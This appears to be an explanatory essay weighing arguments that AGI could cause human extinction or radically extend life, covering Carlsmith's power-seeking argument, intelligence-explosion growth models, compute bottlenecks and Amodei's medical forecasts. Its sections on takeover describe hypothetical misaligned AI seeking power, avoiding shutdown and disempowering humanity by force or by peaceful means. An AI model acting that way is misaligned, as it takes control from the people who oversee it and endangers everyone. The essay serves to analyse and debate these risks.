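# Arguments for and against AGI causing human extinction or greatly extending human life

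## What are the two scenarios, and what does each argument assume?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can do. Superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Some researchers and heads of AI companies expect such systems within years or decades. One prediction is that these systems will cause human extinction. Another is that they will help medicine slow or reverse ageing, so that people live far longer than anyone does now. A person can take both predictions seriously at once, because the arguments for them start from the same premise.

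Human extinction means the death of every human being, so a plague that killed nine people in ten would not count. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. Existential catastrophe is the broadest term and covers extinction as well as any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He distinguished a "bang", in which intelligent life dies out suddenly, from a "crunch", in which human life goes on in some form but humanity can never develop much further. A reader who takes "existential catastrophe" to mean that everyone dies will therefore overstate the claims in much of this literature.

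For the hopeful scenario, the basic measure is period life expectancy, which is how long a newborn would live on average if this year's death rates at every age never changed. Demographers calculate it from mortality hazards. The hazard at a given age is the chance that someone of that age who is alive at the start of the year dies before the end of it. In *Escape Velocity*, the biological theorist Aubrey de Grey (2004) called the survival curve behind this measure a "purely artificial construction", since no real person lives a whole life under one year's death rates. If medicine keeps improving, today's newborns will on average outlive the published figure.

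Radical life extension means slowing or reversing ageing so that people live far longer than they do today, for example well over 100 years on average. *Tragedy and delight*, an ethics paper from 2011, uses 150 years as its example. According to *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, the longest verified lifespan so far is Jeanne Calment's, at 122 years.

Longevity escape velocity is the rate of progress at which medicine adds more than a year of remaining life expectancy each year. De Grey's arithmetic starts from the fact that, at the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. Suppose a woman faces a 2.0% chance of dying this year and would face 2.2% next year at unchanged rates. If medicine meanwhile cuts the death rate at every age by about a tenth, she will still face roughly 2% next year. Her remaining life expectancy will have stopped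 shrinking, and with any faster decline in death rates it would grow. De Grey compares her to someone who has walked off a cliff wearing a jet pack, which only delays the landing unless its thrust is strong enough to lift the wearer. If the 10% annual decline continued indefinitely, he reckoned, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. Escape velocity would not make people immortal, since someone facing a steady 2% risk of death each year would live another 50 years on average.

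### Where the two ideas came from

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces concern about AI and human survival back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In a 1965 passage that later writers kept returning to, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this accelerating progress, driven by AI systems themselves, an "intelligence explosion". *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) reprints the passage, in which Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". His condition was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

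Bostrom's 2002 paper turned the failure of that condition into a scenario. The makers of a superintelligence ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The fault lies in the goal, which the makers specified badly, and malice plays no part. Bostrom placed this scenario only fourth in a rough ranking of sudden extinctions by probability, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. (In 2026 he returned to the subject from another side and asked whether a chance of much longer life could justify a risk of extinction.)

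Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues worked on the danger through the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from Good's work and say the institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) warned that people tend to overestimate how well they understand AI, which leads them to misjudge what it might do. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI says it expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their current understanding or methods.

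The longevity idea developed separately and did not at first depend on AI. De Grey's plan in 2004 was to repair the molecular and cellular damage of ageing, which he divided into seven categories, and to keep improving the repairs. He pointed out that a first round of treatments giving people 20 extra years would also give researchers 20 years to produce the next round. He called this idea "actuarial escape velocity", which later became "longevity escape velocity". He thought effective treatments for humans were probably at least 25 years away and might be 100. The journalist Tad Friend (2025) recalls in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* that many regarded de Grey at the time as "a brilliant crackpot".

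The futurist Ray Kurzweil connected this idea to AI. According to TIME's summary of his account, medical advances currently give people back about four months for every year they age, and AI will speed up those advances until people get back more than twelve. Kurzweil expects this by 2030, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024). The prediction has spread to people who build AI. Friend reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, speculated that AI could double the human lifespan "in five to ten years".

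### The extinction argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for catastrophe into six premises, so that a reader could say exactly where he or she disagreed. The short labels below come from a critic of the argument, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith's claim is that by 2070:

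1. **Possibility.** It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
2. **Incentives.** People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
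3. **Alignment difficulty.** It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever situations they met in use, than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. **Power-seeking.** Some deployed systems will in fact seek power in unintended ways and with a high impact, for which Carlsmith suggests a threshold of more than $1 trillion in damage.
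5. **Disempowerment.** Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe.** This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each of Carlsmith's premises assumes that the earlier ones hold. He estimated the probability that all of them are true at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later.

The first premise requires only that systems be superior at some set of tasks that give power, so they need not be superintelligent. The third is comparative, so it can hold even if safe systems are possible, because unsafe ones may cost less or arrive sooner. It concerns misalignment, which means that an AI has goals, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend and people would not want. To argue that misaligned systems would seek power, Carlsmith relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different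 final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and power. For example, a machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes could both use more computers, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off.

The sixth premise is a value judgement. Someone who expects AI systems to create a wonderful future after taking control could accept the first five premises and reject this one. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI might be right, but he objects to machines forcing that on people who never chose it.

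None of the six premises requires that everyone dies. A prediction of extinction needs a further step:

7. **Death.** The AI systems, or the conditions they create, will kill every human being.

The prediction doesn't need the sixth premise, though, because whether people die out is a question of fact, not of value. Carlsmith treats extinction as one possible route to disempowerment. The means he lists include using biological and nuclear weapons or armed drones, and attacking or simply disregarding the food, water, air and climate that people need. A system could do this without hating humans, if they stood in its way or competed with it for resources. But he also thinks that a misaligned system could gain most of its power peacefully, by supplying goods and services that people want to buy. Developers might even remove an AI's readiness to harm people directly but leave its other power-seeking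 intact. Billions of people could then live on with no say in their future, and everything Carlsmith's argument predicts would have happened without extinction. MIRI, by contrast, regards a superintelligence with the wrong goals as lethal.

The argument also leaves out some roads to extinction altogether, such as a person who uses an obedient AI to design a deadly virus.

### The longevity argument

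Advocates of radical life extension have mostly written for a general audience and have not numbered their premises. Put into the same form as Carlsmith's argument, their reasoning runs like this:

1. **Capability.** AI will far surpass people at intellectual work, including the work of biologists.
2. **Acceleration.** This will make biology and medicine advance much faster.
3. **Treatability.** Ageing will prove to be something that medicine can slow, stop or reverse.
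4. **Delivery.** The treatments will pass trials, win approval and reach large numbers of people.
5. **Mortality.** Death rates will fall at all ages, far enough and for long enough to lengthen lives radically.

Kurzweil says most about the second and fourth steps. In *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*, he writes that medical progress has so far come mostly from hit-or-miss searching, because researchers had no tools for exploring all possible treatments systematically. In a Fortune extract from his 2024 book, he predicts that simulated trials will bring drugs to patients sooner. He expects the technology to overcome political uncertainty and bureaucratic resistance.

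The third step is a claim about the human body, and more computing power can't make it true. The argument depends on this step because the public-health researcher Jay Olshansky told TIME that clean water, vaccines and better surgery are close to their full effect. Living much longer would therefore require treatments that act on the biology of ageing.

The fifth step is needed because a therapy that only a few rich patients received would barely raise the life expectancy of a whole population, however well it worked for them. Longevity escape velocity requires still more, because death rates have to keep falling year after year. The second, third and fourth steps therefore have to succeed repeatedly, against whatever new ailments appear in people older than anyone has been before.

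### Where the two chains overlap

Carlsmith's first premise and the first step of the longevity argument are nearly the same claim. He lists scientific research among the tasks that give power, and an AI that could outdo the best biologists would meet much of his standard of capability. Both arguments also share his second premise, and the hope of curing disease is one of the strong incentives to build such systems. Müller observes that Kurzweil and Bostrom both expect technology to develop rapidly but differ on whether to emphasise the benefits or the risks. He adds that both seem to assume that intelligence is a single scale on which every mind can be ranked, and that neither examines this assumption at length. A successful objection to these shared assumptions would count against both scenarios.

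The two arguments overlap only partly. Carlsmith's systems must plan and understand power, whereas a program that only predicted the effects of drugs might speed up medicine without doing either. Neither argument strictly needs Good's intelligence explosion. Carlsmith puts less weight on very rapid self-improvement than many earlier writers did, and de Grey's original plan relied on human researchers.

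The two arguments diverge on alignment. Every step of the longevity argument after the first assumes that capable AI works for people, or at least leaves them alive and able to run laboratories and hospitals. Its advocates seldom state this assumption, but it amounts to denying that the events in Carlsmith's argument end in extinction.

Slow experiments would delay a cure for ageing, and they might also delay an AI takeover. An AI trying to overpower humanity might need new technology, and Carlsmith notes that some kinds of science require laboratories, workers and physical experiments. Medical research needs the same things. Any of them could be a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of a whole process however fast the other steps become.

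### What "hard to motivate" means

Critics sometimes call one of these scenarios hard to motivate. In philosophy, to motivate a claim is to give reasons for believing it. These critics may grant that every step in the scenario could happen, but they don't think anyone has given strong enough reasons to expect all the steps to happen together.

Thorstad finds it unsurprising that AI systems should be misaligned to some degree. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would count. But the extinction argument assumes a system that gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or gives so much weight to something else that humanity's disempowerment makes no difference to its choices. Examples of small errors in an AI's goals support the claim of mild misalignment, but Thorstad says "more must be said" before they support the claim of severe misalignment.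 He adds that a claim this strong needs a correspondingly strong argument.

The same objection applies to the longevity chain. A drug that lengthens the lives of mice is evidence that ageing can be changed in some animals, but much weaker evidence that treatments will work in humans, reach most of them and keep improving for decades. Friend compares de Grey's reputation today to that of Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift lacked a workable explanation of how the continents could move.

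A defender of either scenario can find better evidence for its weakest step or question how much support a warning needs. Müller does the second in defending the catastrophe argument. He argues that even someone who finds the sceptics' reasons compelling might be wrong, and that with so much at stake, the risk deserves discussion even if its probability is very low.

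## Will AI research by AI lead to machines far more capable than people?

I. J. Good thought that once a machine could design machines better than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But a machine that can design a better successor might design one that is only slightly better, or take ten years to do it.

Thorstad (2024) explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap in 2010 with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each system can design a successor 10% more capable than itself. After 73 generations, the newest system would be about a thousand times as capable as the first, if capability can be measured on such a scale. Chalmers had in mind a machine as far beyond the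 most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His thesis does not specify how long this would take. Seventy-three generations would take about 18 years at three months each, or less than a year and a half at one week each.

### A model of the feedback loop

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones wrote down an equation for how research produces new technology, and several recent papers adapt it to AI. Let S be the level of AI software, measured for instance by how much work a company can get from a fixed stock of chips. Let R be the amount of research effort. Then:

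growth rate of S = constant × R^λ × S^(−β)

The growth rate here is a percentage per year. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve.

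While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so each improvement makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than β and slower if λ is smaller.

If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. If λ is 0.7 instead, the next doubling takes about 1.23 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure for how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of AI training.

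| λ (with β = 1) | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | about 2 years 2 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3 years 9 months |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | about 11 years |

Even at λ = 0.7, where progress keeps slowing, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in just over a decade. Carlsmith's first premise requires only AI that beats the best people at certain tasks that bring power. A fading feedback loop could still produce such AI if AI was already close enough to human ability when the loop began.

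At λ = 1.2 the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many of them would fit into three years. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. He shows that infinite growth in finite time requires the "generation time", the time for one trip around the loop, to shrink towards zero. If every new system took at least three months to build, capability could not become infinite by any date, however large each improvement was, though it could still outgrow any exponential curve. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can now take three months or more. Developers can improve a model after training without starting again, but nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

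Ord also points out that a model in which S measures efficiency describes a growing number of AI workers, which he calls a "labour explosion", rather than cleverer workers. A vast number of mediocre researchers might never match one genius. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore sets separate conditions for the returns from efficiency and from capability, and in its model an explosion happens only if both hold.

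### Are the returns high enough?

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, express the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which must exceed 1. They use estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If that continued and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

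These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for one subfield runs from 0.38 to 2.71, and two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill also had to estimate research effort from the number of people publishing papers in each field. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so they may have credited software research with gains that came from more chips. The λ of 1.40 may reflect this, since λ is at most 1 in Jones's theory. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so the true returns could be higher.

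The economist Tom Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the loop is now, before AI has taken over all the research. They multiply three quantities:

- how much software progress results from extra research effort
- how much research effort results from a more capable AI
- how much capability results from better software

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the return to research effort, which the paper puts at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the response of capability to better software, which the paper puts at 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale for AI models. The third, the response of research effort to capability, must therefore exceed 1/6.5,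 or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher must raise research effort by at least 15%.

For a rough comparison, they spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though they think the fourfold figure is too high. They expect the true gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

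### Why growth might not last

Thorstad, whose criticism of the power-seeking argument appeared above, grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes that its intelligence will then grow explosively until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. He thinks this claim needs extraordinary evidence because rapid growth often levels off. For example, a well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

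His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware between 1971 and 2014, but only by adding labour and money as the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. AI research has used up some easy gains too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of deleting duplicated text from training data, which helps only once. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where replacing the human anglers with AI wouldn't fix the shortage of fish.

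The growth model already accounts for this objection through β. Falling productivity stops an acceleration only if it outpaces growth in research effort, and AI could supply a great deal of effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, assuming that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models. Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders build diminishing returns into their models, but answers that even a small decline becomes very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

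He also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the process gets only ten times faster. That rules out unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 as computing nears physical limits, and they say nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

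Thorstad objects that exponential growth in computing power over decades has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and in the accuracy of weather forecasts. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. This objection partly depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, and a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. But the dependence on scale is also a problem for Chalmers's argument, because "a thousand times as intelligent" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies what to measure.

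Thorstad also finds the positive arguments weak. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who differed only modestly from an average person but helped produce the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that one case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that returns stay high through many later rounds. The example also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but designed no computers. Nick Bostrom divides the effort applied to improving AI by the difficulty of improving it, and gives reasons to expect low difficulty, such as the gains from training on much larger libraries. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but denies that they would last.

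These criticisms work well against arguments that rest on a few examples, but less well against the more modest claims that some defenders now make. For instance, *rebooting the singularity* defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid progress will come after AI starts to contribute to AI research. That requires far less than a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a mouse's.

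### Does computing power limit research?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, most researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the answer to their title's question depends on how well research labour can substitute for computing power. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for scarce chips, and better software alone might produce an explosion. If σ is below 1, adding AI researchers can raise research effort only up to a limit, just as a bakery with one oven can bake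 only so much bread however many bakers it hires. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Attempts to measure σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing have been inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Whether software alone can produce an explosion depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the limited data suggest that it can't, according to Chan and colleagues. If small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models, computing limits progress much less. Researchers can already make some of these predictions, but some important inventions pay off mainly at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

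Better judgement could also loosen the limit, because a researcher who picks the right experiments needs fewer of them and can make more progress with the same chips.

### What AI systems could do in 2026

In September 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligent AI. He wrote that nobody knows how to build it, that it is many key innovations away if it is possible at all, and that enlarging today's language models "won't be nearly enough". The companies expect AI to find the missing innovations, which Newport dismissed as a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people avoid technical details. One reader replied that between early 2026 and September the best models went from under 2% to complete success on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language.

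Newport is right that nobody has published a design for a superintelligence. But his conclusion depends on AI being unable to produce the missing innovations. His essay contains no evidence on whether it can, though other people have collected some.

Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's figures on its own use of AI. AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Anthropic sells this AI, and the share of code it writes does not measure its share of the discoveries. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

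In *TasteVal*, Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn (2026) measured judgement directly. They wrote eight new research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model, and kept them private so that no AI could have seen the answers. The AI being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

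They tested 20 models. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match a given result with less than half the computing time. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert.

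The quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. Recent models reach a good answer much sooner, but their final answers have improved at the same pace as before. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component. This gives Newport some support, although none of the human experts' submissions had one either. In real research, the scoring method is often hidden. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. They also chose the problem in every task, so the test can't show whether AI would choose good ones.

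AI has produced new ideas in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture, a famous open problem until then, concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard puzzles. Aaronson wrote that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. This counts against the idea that language models can only recombine what people have already written. However, a computer can check such a proof step by step, while finding out whether a new way of training AI works may require a costly experiment.

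The research group METR measures the longest software tasks an AI can complete at a set success rate, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. In May 2026 it found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take an expert 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to Chan and colleagues, the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend held, by mid-2028 AI would handle projects that take an expert several months.

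Forecasters have tended to underestimate this kind of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports predictions that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) made in late 2025 about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that was only five problems out of fifteen. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median expert expected METR's 80% figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos came close in May. The panel still expects slower long-term progress than many AI companies do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and put the most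 likely date around 2050 if that happens.

None of these trends shows by itself that AI is speeding up its own progress, because companies were also buying more chips and hiring more people, and either could make models improve faster. In a runaway process, AI would contribute enough to keep progress accelerating even after staff and chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI had not yet reached that point. Their calculation left out research judgement, so Jaffe and Sherburn added their own result to it. If AI directed every experiment and no money went to human researchers, progress would keep accelerating on its own across most of the plausible range of values. If a third of research spending still went to people, this would happen only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call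 these calculations "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", because their small, quickly scored tasks may not resemble the work of building the largest models.

An acceleration might also be limited to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve AI software from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress could speed up in programming and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answer, but be much slower in work with no such check. AI could then become superhuman at improving its own software well before it became a better biologist or military strategist than any human.

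## How much can intelligence achieve without time, experiments and equipment?

An AI that was better than every biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow. Both scenarios depend on turning plans into physical results, which takes materials, equipment and time. People who agree that AI will become very capable disagree widely about how much these requirements will slow it down.

### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

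*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is one of the fullest forecasts of what AI could do for medicine. Amodei assumes that "powerful AI" will arrive reasonably soon and asks what would happen in the five to ten years afterwards. The system he describes would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work by itself for days or weeks, and run laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

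Amodei thinks such a country would neither transform the world within days nor make little difference. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way: once there is plenty of it, something else runs short. He lists five candidates:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take a certain time to grow, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
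- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people do.
- People impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials, and they are slow to change their habits.
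- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

In biology he expects the first three to matter most, and human constraints to matter later, when a treatment reaches trials. He still expects a large acceleration, because he pictures AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs the people or robots who carry them out, and invents new methods. A program that only analysed existing data would achieve far less.

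Amodei forecasts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Many began as small projects that few people thought promising.

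These examples are a biased sample because they are all successes. They don't show how many equally ingenious ideas failed in the laboratory, or how much of the 25-year delay was spent developing other tools that gene editing needed. They support the claim that better thinking would speed up biology, but the factor of ten is, as Amodei acknowledges, a guess.

The results he expects include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He argues that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century, so another doubling would continue the trend. He adds that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. Once people lived to 150, medicine might reach longevity escape velocity, though he says there is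 no guarantee that biology allows it.

The prediction about lifespan has weaker support than the one about disease. Amodei acknowledges that last century's gains in lifespan came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, and that slowing ageing will take different treatments. He still relies on the trend because he thinks smooth trends in complex things usually combine many different causes.

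Nobody could observe a 150-year lifespan within ten years, and the essay acknowledges in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan without yet knowing it. To work quickly, researchers would need biomarkers, which are bodily measurements of how fast someone is ageing. These would have to stay reliable once researchers began designing drugs to improve them, since a drug might improve a blood test result without lengthening anyone's life.

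Amodei has since written about the dangers too. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, describes his January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", as a warning about imminent risks that also proposes remedies. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) reports that he coupled his medical hopes with warnings about misuse, economic disruption and loss of human control. But his medical forecast has become more definite. In September 2026 he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, according to Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) covers a November video for investors in which he made a similar prediction about cancer and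 Alzheimer's disease.

In the 2024 essay, the five to ten years start when powerful AI arrives. The timelines in the 2026 predictions start from the present, so they make sense only if such AI already exists or is very close. The investors' video also came from a company that was about to sell shares. Amodei wrote in 2024 that he usually said little about AI's benefits, partly because AI companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists.

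### How one slow step limits the whole

Thorstad's example of a bottleneck follows from a general rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law and which takes one line to derive. Let p be the share of a project's original time that goes on work AI can accelerate, and let s be how many times faster AI makes that work. The rest of the project still takes 1 − p of the original time, and the accelerated part takes p/s. Therefore:

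speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of original time that AI accelerates (p) | Speed-up if that work goes 10 times faster | Speed-up if it goes 100 times faster | Speed-up if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

To make a project ten times faster, AI has to cut the time it takes by 90%. If AI does its share of the work 100 times faster than people, that share must have taken up about 91% of the project's original time. If AI is only ten times faster, the lower end of Amodei's range, it must speed up every part of the project, including the growth of cells.

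Amodei's forecast ranges from fifty years of progress in ten, a fivefold speed-up, to a hundred years in five, a twentyfold one. For a single project, that would mean AI cutting the time needed by 80% to 95%. If a fifth of the original time were spent on waiting that nobody could shorten, the project could be at most five times faster, however intelligent the AI was.

Mion reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. Researchers would have to test it in living cells and wait for the results to find out whether it does.

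### The case for slow progress

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly defines "thinkism" as the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. His main examples are cancer and ageing. He argues that no mind could work out how the human body functions just by reading all the existing scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain enough of the right data. Researchers would have to run many more experiments, whose results would often conflict and call for further experiments. Most experiments on living things take days, months or years.

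Kelly sees two problems with using simulations to avoid waiting for experiments. A simulation runs faster than the thing it imitates only because it leaves something out, and a model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does. Researchers also have to check any simplified model against real cells or patients, which takes as long as the cells or patients take to respond. Simulations can still help by showing which experiments are most promising.

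Despite his strong wording, Kelly accepts that AI will significantly accelerate discovery and denies only that the results will be instant. Amodei also denies that they will be instant, and writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Kelly doesn't estimate how much time researchers could save, so his argument is strong against a cure within days but does not settle whether a century of medical progress could happen in ten years.

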